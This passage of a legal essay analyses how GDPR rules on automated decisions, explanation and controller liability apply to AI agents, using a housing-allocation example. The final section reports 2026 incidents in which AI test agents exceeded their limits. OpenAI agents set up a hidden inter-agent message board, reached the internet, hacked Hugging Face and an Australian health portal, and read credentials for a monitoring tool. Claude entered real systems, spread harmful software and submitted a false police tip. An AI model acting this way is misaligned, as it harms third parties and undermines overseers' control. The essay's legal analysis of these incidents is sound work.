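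An Austrian case shows courts struggling with this. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to use software that estimated each job-seeker's chances of finding work and sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects, which would influence the support they received. The Austrian data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, but the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December (case W256 2235360-1). It reasoned that the counsellors had the final say and had instructions to examine the computer's result, and that the decisions did not become automated just because some counsellors might adopt that result unthinkingly.

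The Austrian court looked at what counsellors were supposed to do, which is nearly the reverse of Hamburg's focus on what reviewers are in a position to do. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set the ruling aside on 21 December 2023, in light of the Luxembourg court's SCHUFA judgment two weeks earlier. It held that a counsellor's final say was not enough to rule out an automated decision if the computed result was in fact decisive, and it sent the case back to the lower court. Because the AMS both ran the system and employed the counsellors, this supports Hamburg's view that SCHUFA can apply within one organisation. However, the case concerned a statistical score, and one country's courts do not settle EU law.

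### Who has to understand the model?

Hamburg's analogy is weaker on who owes which duties. The Court held that the producer of the score makes the decision. If a court applied that literally to the housing association's agent, the developer of the language model would be deciding who gets a flat. That would be absurd, because the developer does not assess tenants for its own purposes and may never learn that they exist. Hamburg sensibly places the duty to check on the user instead. But this leaves the information gap from SCHUFA open, because an applicant who wants to know why the model recommended against her can only ask the association, which does not know either.

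The authority responds that developers must create transparency. This is sound advice, but Article 22 imposes no such duty on a developer that is not itself a controller. The release also suggests that the requirement can only be met through close human control of the AI's training. Almost no deployer has that control, because deployers such as housing associations use models like GPT or Claude that other companies train.

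The analogy fits much better if a separate company screens tenants for hundreds of landlords, using its own data and criteria, and sends each landlord a recommendation. That company is in nearly the same position as SCHUFA, and it also resembles Workday in the case before Judge Lin.

A language model's output also differs from a credit score in that it can include reasons a reviewer can check, which partly helps the deployer. A bank clerk who receives only a score can do little except compare it with a threshold. A housing officer who reads that an applicant's income is too low for the rent can check the applicant's payslips. She can notice, without knowing how the model works, that it misread a monthly salary as a yearly one. So Hamburg's demand that reviewers understand the machine's logic may be too strict where they can judge the file independently.

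It may also be too lenient, because a language model can produce a good reason that had little to do with its recommendation. The officer could confirm that the income is low and approve the rejection without noticing that the agent recommended accepting three people with lower incomes. An explanation is more useful to the applicant than to the officer, because the applicant needs something specific to dispute. Mike (2026) argues that explanations are legally necessary for people to contest automated decisions, but not enough without genuine human oversight and other institutional safeguards.

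Other regulators broadly share Hamburg's concern with what reviewers can do in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a report on human oversight in September 2025. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the report identifies common false assumptions about oversight and suggests practical safeguards, but it isn't binding. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar idea into law by defining a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

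Fuchs and three other officials from Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein have proposed using the EU's AI Act to make such phrases more precise. HmbBfDI's *Eine Brücke zwischen DSGVO und KI-VO* (2025) introduces their draft discussion paper, "The Bridge Blueprint", which uses the AI Act's technical requirements to make the GDPR's abstract principles concrete, including for automated decisions. The AI Act's rules on human oversight could then help determine what counts as meaningful review under the GDPR's Article 22.

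### How often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

All of these authorities assume that a reviewer with enough expertise, time and authority will catch a good share of the machine's mistakes, but the experimental evidence is discouraging.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each image, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust them. The researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

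The least experienced radiologists gave the right category for 79.7% of the images when the supposed AI's suggestion was right, and for 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the very experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced then gave the wrong category more often than the right one. The sample was small, and no patient's health depended on the answers. However, these were specialists looking at the original images, while many people who review AI output never look at the original material.

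The EU's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on the sort of decision Article 22 is about. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, and their oversight did not prevent the first AI's discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices showed less gender bias, though their own prejudices still affected the outcome.

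In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the study concludes that reviewers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. This is a problem for Hamburg's test, which focuses mainly on reviewers' ability to override a recommendation. A bank employee can have the knowledge, time and authority to depart from a biased recommendation and still see no reason to. Discrimination is also unusually hard to detect one file at a time, because each rejection may look defensible and the pattern only shows up when somebody compares the rejected women with the accepted men.

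Human review still has some value. The radiologists corrected some of the wrong suggestions, and Claude Code users turned down plans far more often than small requests. But a deployer can't assume that a review works just because qualified people carry it out.

### Reviewing 540 rejections

The housing officer has 540 recommended rejections to review, and her manager wants to know whether the law requires her to spend 20 seconds or eight minutes on each file. The review would take three hours at the faster pace and 72 hours, or nine full working days, at the slower one.

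No provision sets a minimum number of minutes for review. In 20 seconds the officer can read the agent's summary and click, but she cannot open the application or weigh an explanation of why somebody fell behind with the rent in 2023. If the rejections depend on that kind of judgment, three hours is not enough for meaningful review and would fail Hamburg's test on time alone. Eight minutes gives her a fair chance of reading the application properly. It doesn't guarantee that her review is meaningful, since she may spend the time reading a longer summary by the same agent, or may know that her manager will complain if she overturns too many rejections.

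Some files also take less time to check than others. Suppose 300 of the 540 applicants earn more than a fixed income limit, and the other 240 lost out because the agent rated their circumstances as less pressing. Checking an income figure against a payslip may take only 20 seconds if the system shows the officer the payslip itself, so the 300 files would take an hour and 40 minutes. The other 240, at eight minutes each, would take 32 hours. The total of just under 34 hours is still most of a working week, but it is less than half the 72 hours needed to spend eight minutes on every file. The officer would also spend nearly all her time on files where her judgment could change the result.

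The building has 60 flats, so every applicant the agent wrongly accepted has taken a place from somebody else. An officer who sees only the rejected files cannot tell whether those applicants had a stronger case than the ones the agent accepted. If she overturns a rejection, she has to withdraw one of the 60 offers or tell the applicant that they deserved a flat but none is left. When she reviews the files after the offers have gone out, she has much less scope to decide than the procedure suggests.

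Suppose she overturns 11 of the 540 rejections, about 2%. A critic will say that she is a rubber stamp, and the association will say that its agent is very good. Either could be right, because very different reviews can produce the same override rate. If the agent made exactly 11 mistakes and she found them all, her review was perfect. If it made 54, she missed at least 43. She could also have picked 11 files at random because her manager had asked for some evidence of independent thinking.

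To interpret the rate, the association needs an independent estimate of how often the agent is wrong. A second officer could decide 60 randomly chosen files without seeing the recommendations, which would take one working day at eight minutes each. The association could also add some files with known errors, without notice, and count how many the reviewing officer catches, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its test of Claude Code. Records of which documents the reviewing officer opened, and for how long, would also help.

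This creates some difficulty for SCHUFA, which relied heavily on the finding that banks refused applicants with an insufficient score in almost all cases. A high rate of agreement was good evidence there because the banks depended on SCHUFA's assessment and could hardly check it. But if the housing officer reads each file and independently reaches the agent's answer, she may agree with it just as often without depending on it. The better test is whether she would have decided differently if the agent had recommended the opposite. The experiments measure something close to this, and a deployer that wants to prove its review is meaningful should too.

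### If the agent sends the rejections itself

If the association lets the agent send the letters, no officer is involved, so each rejection is a decision based solely on automated processing. This conclusion doesn't depend on SCHUFA. Staff may have written the selection criteria, but they took no part in the decision about any particular applicant. A manager watching a dashboard with a stop button wouldn't change this, because she could halt all 540 letters without having considered any of them. Promising that an employee will look again if an applicant complains doesn't make the original decision human either. Such a promise is one of the safeguards that the GDPR requires for certain permitted automated decisions.

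The same is true if the association told the agent only to prepare drafts and the agent sent them anyway. Article 22 is about what happens to the applicant, and it does not exempt decisions that the deployer never intended to automate. Such an association is probably worse off than one that chose automation openly, because it will not have asked for consent or prepared a way to contest the result. An association that wants only drafts should therefore not give the agent permission to send them.

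Some agents decide the outcome of an application without sending a rejection. An agent might notice that a payslip is missing, email the applicant, wait three days and close the file as incomplete. The officer receives no recommendation and sees only the complete applications. The applicant loses her chance of a flat just as she would if she were rejected by letter, so the broad meaning that the Court gives to "decision" should cover this. Such decisions are easy to overlook because most people would describe closing an incomplete file as administration. Hamburg's example of software that sorts applications in advance raises the same problem whenever nobody reviews the lowest-ranked ones.

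Once Article 22 applies, the association needs an exception, and the most likely one is that the automated decision is necessary for entering into a contract. The Hamburg authority reads this exception narrowly. Its press release gives the example of an online application that needs an immediate and binding answer. The 2018 guidelines say that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may have no practical alternative to an automated first sift. The housing association has 600 applications and has calculated that a proper review would take at most 72 hours. That is expensive but clearly possible, so the association would struggle to argue that full automation is necessary.

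The European Commission proposed to change this in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law published on 19 November 2025. Under its version of Article 22, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The 72 hours would then no longer count against the association. The proposal would also reword the "right not to be subject to" such decisions as a list of conditions under which a controller may make them. This rewording may change less than it seems to, because the Court already treats Article 22(1) as a prohibition with exceptions.

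Datenschutz PRAXIS's *DSGVO-Reformdiskussion voll in Fahrt* (2025) reported that no initiative to reform the GDPR had yet produced a final result, and expected that to change in 2026. The Commission's text has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. Even then, it would keep the phrase "based solely on automated processing" and would not define meaningful review, so courts would still have to decide when an officer's approval counts. But deployers would have less reason to pretend that she had decided, because a company that may lawfully let its agent reject applicants for a contract gains little by paying somebody to click "approve" 540 times.

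## The Hamburg credit-card fine and a deployer's duties under data protection law

A company that lawfully automates a decision still has to explain it. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately explaining its automated credit-card decisions.

According to HmbBfDI's press release of 30 September, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company's software rejected several customers' credit card applications even though their credit was good. No employee took part in the decisions. When the customers asked for reasons, the company's answers were too general for them to work out why they had been rejected. HmbBfDI's annual activity report, *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), adds that such a refusal matters because people without a credit card often cannot book a hotel or a rental car.

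The authority fined the company for failing to explain its automated decisions. It did not find that the company had no right to automate them, and an online credit card application is close to its own example of a decision that may have to be automatic. According to the authority, when a company collects someone's data, it must tell them that it makes automated decisions and explain the criteria (Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) of the GDPR). If they ask later, it must also tell them which factors were decisive in their case (Article 15(1)(h)). It must do both in language they can understand (Article 12(1)).

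The company improved its procedures during the case and worked out with the authority how to word rejections so that applicants could understand them without learning its legitimate secrets. The authority considerably reduced the fine for this. The company accepted the fine, so no court has examined the authority's reasoning. For breaches of this kind, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €492,000 fine is modest by that standard, but it was nearly two-thirds of the roughly €775,000 in fines the authority had imposed that year by the end of September.

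### What the deployer owes the applicant

If the housing association lets its agent reject the 540 applicants with no officer involved, it needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2). It is doubtful that automated rejection is necessary for a contract, since the association could review the files in 72 hours. The association could also rely on an EU or national law that authorises the decision and contains safeguards, but it probably won't find one. That leaves explicit consent, which must be freely given. Consent isn't free if an applicant would lose her chance of a flat by refusing, so the association would have to offer a human decision to anyone who prefers one, and the agent would not save much work if 400 applicants did.

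Article 22(4) prohibits basing an automated decision on health data or other especially sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions also require suitable safeguards. An agent that reads letters from housing applicants may receive such data, because applicants often mention an illness to strengthen their case. The ban has no exception for decisions that favour the person, so the agent can break the rule even by moving somebody up the list because of her asthma.

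Under the contract and consent exceptions, the association must at least let a rejected applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, lists what the person who intervenes needs. Much of the list resembles Hamburg's, but the AEPD also asks whether anybody is pressuring the reviewer not to dispute the machine's decision. Even a successful challenge would do little for an applicant once all 60 flats have been let, so the association would have to delay signing the leases, or keep a few flats back, until applicants have had time to object.

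### Explaining what the agent actually did

The leading ruling on explaining automated decisions is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, so it didn't explain why she had been refused the contract.

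An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should get the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the agency to hand over a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step is not short and clear enough to count as an explanation. The company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material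 to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

The "actually applied" requirement in that ruling is hard for a deployer of a language model to meet. The easiest way to explain a rejection is to ask the agent for its reasons, but the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. A letter based on them could be as misleading as the one CK received, and the association would have no way to tell.

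The deployer therefore needs a record made at the time of the decision. It should include the application as the agent received it, the instructions and criteria then in force, whatever the agent retrieved from its memory, internal files or the web, each tool call with its result, the final ranking and the exact model version. The AEPD also recommends recording the settings that control randomness in the model's output, so that the deployer can rerun the same inputs and repeat the decision.

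With such a record, the association can run the kind of test the Court had in mind. It could run an applicant's file 20 times unchanged and 20 times with her income raised by 10%, leaving the other 599 applications as they were. If the agent rejects the original 19 times and the altered version three times, the association can tell her with some confidence that her income was decisive. If it rejects both versions about half the time, the truthful explanation is that she was rejected by chance, which is a more serious problem for the association than how to word the letter.

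The test is not a guaranteed defence for every system, because the Court said only that a national court could find this sort of information sufficient for profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's. Running the test before the letters go out would be safer, because vendors withdraw old models and a deployer that waits for a complaint may no longer be able to repeat the decision.

A log of 600 people's finances and illnesses is itself personal data, which the association must protect and eventually delete. The log can also be used to monitor the employees who use the agent. The AEPD says that components such as the language model should store as little content as possible, while the controller keeps a separate record for each of its activities. That seems right, because it leaves the evidence with the organisation that must give the explanation.

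Logs don't help a deployer meet the duty to explain the criteria in advance. If the association only tells the agent to "choose the most suitable tenants", nobody can tell applicants what the criteria are, because the agent will decide them during the task. The association has to set them first. The AEPD suggests that a deployer can fix the main steps of a task by hand and let the agent work out only the details, which gives up some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive.

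If an officer makes the decision herself, Article 22 no longer applies, but the applicant may still have a right to an explanation. Clyde & Co points to Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which covers significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

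### When the agent uses data nobody told it to use

Suppose the association has set its criteria and kept its records, but the agent, without being asked, searches the web for information about an applicant, finds a newspaper report that she once fought an eviction, and moves her to the bottom of the list. Is the association still the controller, the party that determines the purposes and means of the processing?

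The AEPD counts an agent's autonomy as one of the controller's design decisions. The controller can limit the agent to proposing actions for a human to carry out, let it act while a human monitors it, or choose something in between. To work out who has which duties, the AEPD recommends imagining the same task without AI. Its example is an agent that notices a business trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels and buys the tickets. An office assistant or a travel agency could do all of that, and the data protection analysis should start as it would if they did.

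That method sensibly treats the association as the controller here. The association would be the controller if an assistant had looked the applicant up while sorting applications, and it gave the agent both the task and the browser. It therefore needs a legal basis for using the newspaper report. Under Article 14 it must also normally tell the applicant within a month that it has the information and where it came from, and it will miss that deadline if nobody reads the log.

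The AEPD's guidance isn't binding, and the authority calls it an introductory study, but it is unusually specific about the roles of firms other than the deployer. A company that supplies the whole agent as a service is normally a processor, meaning a firm that handles personal data on the controller's behalf. The provider of an outside language model that receives applicants' details as part of the task has the same role. A car rental firm that supplies an employee's billing information is a controller in its own right. A website operator that only gives the agent its opening hours, and cannot link the request to anybody, has no role under data protection law.

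Under Article 28(10), a processor becomes a controller when it breaks the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing itself. A vendor clearly does this if it uses the applications to train its next model without the association's permission. The newspaper search is a harder case because the vendor neither planned it nor gained from it, and it would be odd to say that a company determines a purpose by selling software that malfunctions. The argument for treating the vendor as a controller would be stronger if it had built web searches into its screening product after the association told it not to, because someone at the vendor would then have made a choice. Even then, the purpose would still be choosing the association's tenants.

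This classification matters less for compensation than it seems to, because Article 82(2) makes a processor liable if it acts outside or against the controller's lawful instructions, whether or not it has become a controller. If the association had banned web searches in its contract and the vendor's service ran one anyway, the applicant could have a claim against both. If both are responsible, each owes her the full amount, and the one that pays can recover the other's share.

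Fines follow a slightly different rule. In case C-683/21, about a Lithuanian Covid app, the Court of Justice held in December 2023 that an authority can fine a controller for what its processor does, unless the processor acted for its own purposes, in a way incompatible with the controller's arrangements, or in a way to which nobody could reasonably think the controller had agreed. A deployer with clear contractual limits and matching permissions could rely on this exception. A deployer that only wrote "do not search the web" in the agent's prompt and left the browser switched on would have a much weaker case.

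### Does losing control excuse the deployer?

The association's remaining defence is Article 82(3), which frees a controller from paying compensation if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The Court of Justice treats this as fault liability, but presumes that the controller was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

Two judgments indicate how hard that is. The CJEU's *GP/juris GmbH* (2024), case C-741/21, began when a German legal database company kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected to it. The lawyer sued for damages in Saarbrücken, as Heuking's *Data protection breach* (2024) recounts. The company answered that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee had not followed instructions. The Court held that this was not enough. A controller must make sure that its staff apply its instructions correctly, and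 if it could escape liability by blaming a disobedient employee, the right to compensation would protect people much less.

The other judgment, in case C-340/21, concerned outside hackers who broke into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency in 2019, after which data about more than six million people appeared on the internet. The Court ruled in December 2023 that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. However, the agency had to prove that its security was appropriate. The fact that criminals had caused the damage did not free it from liability unless it could show that no breach of its own duties had contributed.

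Neither case involved AI, but together they cover the main ways a deployer loses control of an agent. An agent that ignores an instruction puts its deployer in much the same position as the database company. If anything, the deployer has a weaker excuse, because it can often remove an agent's ability to open a web page, while an employer cannot do that to an employee. When a fraudster takes over the agent with a planted instruction, the case looks more like the Bulgarian one, and the result depends on what precautions the deployer can prove it took.

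The AEPD's guidance could become useful evidence on that point. The AEPD tells controllers to assume that failures will occur and plan for them. As a bare minimum, it recommends the "rule of 2" from browser security, under which an agent without human supervision should never be able to take in material from untrusted sources, reach sensitive information and act automatically all at once. The association's agent reads letters from 600 strangers, can open tenants' files and sends its own emails, so it has all three abilities. A deployer in that position would struggle to prove that it was in no way responsible for a hijacking. Putting an employee in charge of supervision does not solve the problem, because the AEPD warns against moving all the responsibility onto the supervisor when the fault lies in the design.

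A claim to the exemption might succeed if the association had blocked web access, tested the block and monitored the log, and a hidden fault at the platform had disabled the block for an hour. The association could then argue that none of its own failings had caused the damage. But it would have done nearly everything right and lost control because of somebody else's mistake, and the exemption offers little to a deployer that simply did not know what its agent would do.

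An authority must prove more to impose a fine. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), a case about tenants' data held by a Berlin landlord, the Court held that a fine requires an intentional or negligent breach, although the company's management need not have known about it. A first failure that was hard to foresee might therefore lead to compensation without a fine, but the same failure a month later, with the same permissions still in place, would look negligent.

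The applicant may not receive much money in any case. In the database company's case, the Court also held that courts should not use the criteria for fines to calculate compensation, and that a breach of the GDPR is not in itself damage. She therefore has to show that she suffered some damage. Under the Bulgarian ruling, a well-founded fear of misuse can qualify. But the CJEU held in case C-687/21, where an electronics shop had handed a customer's paperwork to the wrong person, that a purely hypothetical risk does not. An applicant who lost a flat because of an old newspaper report has a more tangible loss, if she can prove that she would otherwise have got the flat.

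### Could there be an "agent excess"?

German data protection law makes one exception to an employer's responsibility, which lawyers call employee excess. An employee who uses the organisation's data for her own purposes becomes the controller of that use, and the employer is not responsible for it as controller.

Hamburg's authority applied this in a case described in its 2025 activity report. Two hospital employees had opened the electronic file of a colleague who was a patient there. The authority concluded that neither was involved in his treatment and fined them both, regardless of whether their motive was curiosity or sympathy. One accepted the fine. The other objected, and Hamburg's local court dropped her case after two days of hearings because, in the judge's view, nobody had proved that she was not involved in the treatment.

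The doctrine moves responsibility from the organisation to a person who acted for her own purposes and can pay a fine, so it doesn't extend to an agent that opens files without permission. If it did, the applicant would have no one to hold to account, because an agent can't be a controller and owns nothing. The agent in the example exceeded its permissions in order to do the association's work, and if an officer had done the same, the association would have remained the controller.

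This also shows a limit of the AEPD's comparison with an office assistant. An assistant who acts outside her role can become responsible in her employer's place. An agent cannot, so a deployer may be the controller for more of what its agent does than of what its staff do.

Employee excess does apply to the people who misuse an agent. If a housing officer gets the agent to find her former husband's new address, she is pursuing her own purpose, so she is the controller of that search. A fraudster who plants an instruction in an email is likewise the controller of the search it triggers. The association may still owe compensation in both cases if it gave the agent access to far more data than the work required.

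### Purposes that nobody chose

So far the agent has always served the purpose of a person or company, well or badly. *Datenschutzrechtliche Verantwortung bei Multiagenten-Systemen* (Freidank, 2025), a lawyer's conference talk, argues that this may not hold when many agents interact, because behaviour that nobody specified can emerge, and with it new purposes and means. Agents running a marketplace, for instance, might cooperate to increase profits and start producing new analyses of consumers' behaviour. A network that distributes data among its members might develop a new way of processing it. The companies might begin as joint controllers, who determine purposes and means together, and end up with processing that none of them had decided on.

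Suppose 30 landlords each tell an agent to reduce unpaid rent. The agents exchange information, and after some months they have a shared list of tenants to avoid. No landlord proposed the list or knows it exists. If a controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, who is the controller of this list?

One answer is that the landlords did choose the purpose, avoiding unpaid rent, and that the list is only a means to it. The Court of Justice also reads "controller" broadly. It has held that a party can be a joint controller without seeing any of the data, if it influences the processing for its own purposes. All 30 landlords benefit from the list, and each left an agent free to talk to the others.

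*Fashion ID* (C-40/17) limits that reading. In that 2019 case, about a shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, the Court held the shop responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. A landlord could similarly argue that it is responsible for what its own agent disclosed, but not for anything that happened later. If all 30 argue this, the list itself may have no controller. Freidank lists graded responsibility among the possible remedies, and asks whether "controller" should be defined even more broadly.

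His argument is stronger as a warning about compliance than as a defence. The GDPR requires a controller to specify its purposes when it collects data. Fritz, Pfleger and Duschnig (2026) observe in *AI Agents* that this gets harder when an agent decides some of the processing steps only while it is running. Using tenants' data for a purpose that nobody specified is normally a breach, and each landlord that supplied the data without limiting its use has contributed to it. A court would probably rather stretch the definition of a controller than leave a blacklisted tenant with no one to complain to. If it treated the landlords as joint controllers, Article 26 would let her exercise her rights against any of them, though she would first have to find out that the list exists.

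## The agents that left their test environments in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each deployed agents of their own that got into other organisations' computers in 2026, mostly during tests. Each company was both developer and deployer, so neither could point to a separate developer, as a landlord whose agent misbehaves can. The law still has trouble with what happened, even without a long chain of companies to untangle.

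### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, including one it never meant to release, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck began looking for answers outside the test, and 93% of the exercises they discussed with one another came from those 198. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold the solutions.

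The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service for installing software, and agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began using the service as a message board. On 26 May one of them used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access late that month. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced it to the message board, but those on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally wiped the message board, and restarted the tests.

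By 8 July the agents had regained both the board and the internet connection. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped them, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI detected odd activity inside its own network. On 20 July it worked out that its agents had also attacked Hugging Face, and it made this public on 21 July.

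OpenAI had a good deal of control beforehand. It had isolated the machines on which the agents ran and given the agents no internet access, except that they could use one service that had it. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning but didn't run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimated that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also left out the safeguards included in customers' versions, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI could have stopped the runs at any time. It was slow to do so partly because the people who dealt with the crash in July did not know what their colleagues had seen in May.

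By 19 July, OpenAI's ability to monitor the agents was also at risk. Axios reports that the agents had read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis of the incident on the same day as OpenAI's report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That week includes the attack but not the alarm on 27 June or the response to the crash, which involve the decisions a court would probably care about most. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of those decisions. The account is fairly candid, and OpenAI concedes in it that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

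### The Medicare statistics site

Another OpenAI agent, which was supposed to research public spending on medicine, had already broken into an Australian government website. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. Then, early on 19 June, Canberra time, it got into the statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records, which the government keeps in separate systems.

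Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff found the message a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

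Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and complained about OpenAI's delay in reporting it and its choice of mailbox. His government is also investigating why its own systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

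OpenAI's four weeks of checking facts after 12 August are hard to justify, because the fact that mattered most to Services Australia was that somebody could get into its server. OpenAI's excuse for the period before 12 August is that it did not know, but it had the records from 19 June onwards and nobody had looked at them.

### Anthropic's breaches and the false tip to police

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest dating from April. On 27 July it notified the organisations whose systems its model Claude had entered, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed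 anything.

The test environment in these cases was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided it, so Claude reached real systems without breaking out of anything. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and Claude assumed the real companies it found were part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, it got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems before the host site removed it. The third model worked out that its target was real and stopped.

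Anthropic nominally had permissions and isolation in place, but neither it nor Irregular had properly checked the internet connection, and neither was watching the logs in real time. A fourth incident was later found in a test run by Irregular, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If a victim sued Anthropic, it could try to recover part of the damages from Irregular, depending on their contract. In its July report, however, Anthropic is unusually generous and says it is fixing the problems as if it alone were responsible.

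The July report also attributed the incidents more to faulty operation than to the model's behaviour. In a later assessment, Anthropic was more critical of Claude and identified two recurring problems: a tendency to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet, and a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The difference could matter in court, because a badly configured test is a mistake by whoever ran it, while a model's recklessness might persist when a customer deploys it.

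Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, made the false police tip without breaking into any system. On 18 July Anthropic had it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page with a form for information about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the form, claiming to remember somebody "matching the description" near the scene, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, among other things, but admitted that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

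The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay unacceptable. Two days later Anthropic published a report on this and other unintended actions, several of them on US government websites. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes.

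This incident most resembles ordinary office work. Anthropic gave the agent a list of prohibited actions, and the agent did something harmful that wasn't on the list. A housing association that tells its agent "do not make payments or delete files" has given it the same kind of list.

### Whose access was it? Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American law against breaking into computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its most relevant offence applies to whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information. A prosecutor in the Hugging Face case would therefore have to show that OpenAI accessed the servers, that it had no authorisation, and that it did so intentionally. The lack of authorisation is easy to show. A recent ruling makes it difficult for a company to argue that the agent, rather than the company, accessed the servers.

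The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon objected, and a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store while the case went on. On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to such agents, according to WSGR's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

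The court found that Amazon was unlikely to win because Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. The users had, by using the assistant through their own computers. The act applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", in a passage quoted by McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. They also read the criminal statute narrowly because they worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution. They reached the same result under California's similar law, but did not hold that agents have a right to enter websites whose owners object.

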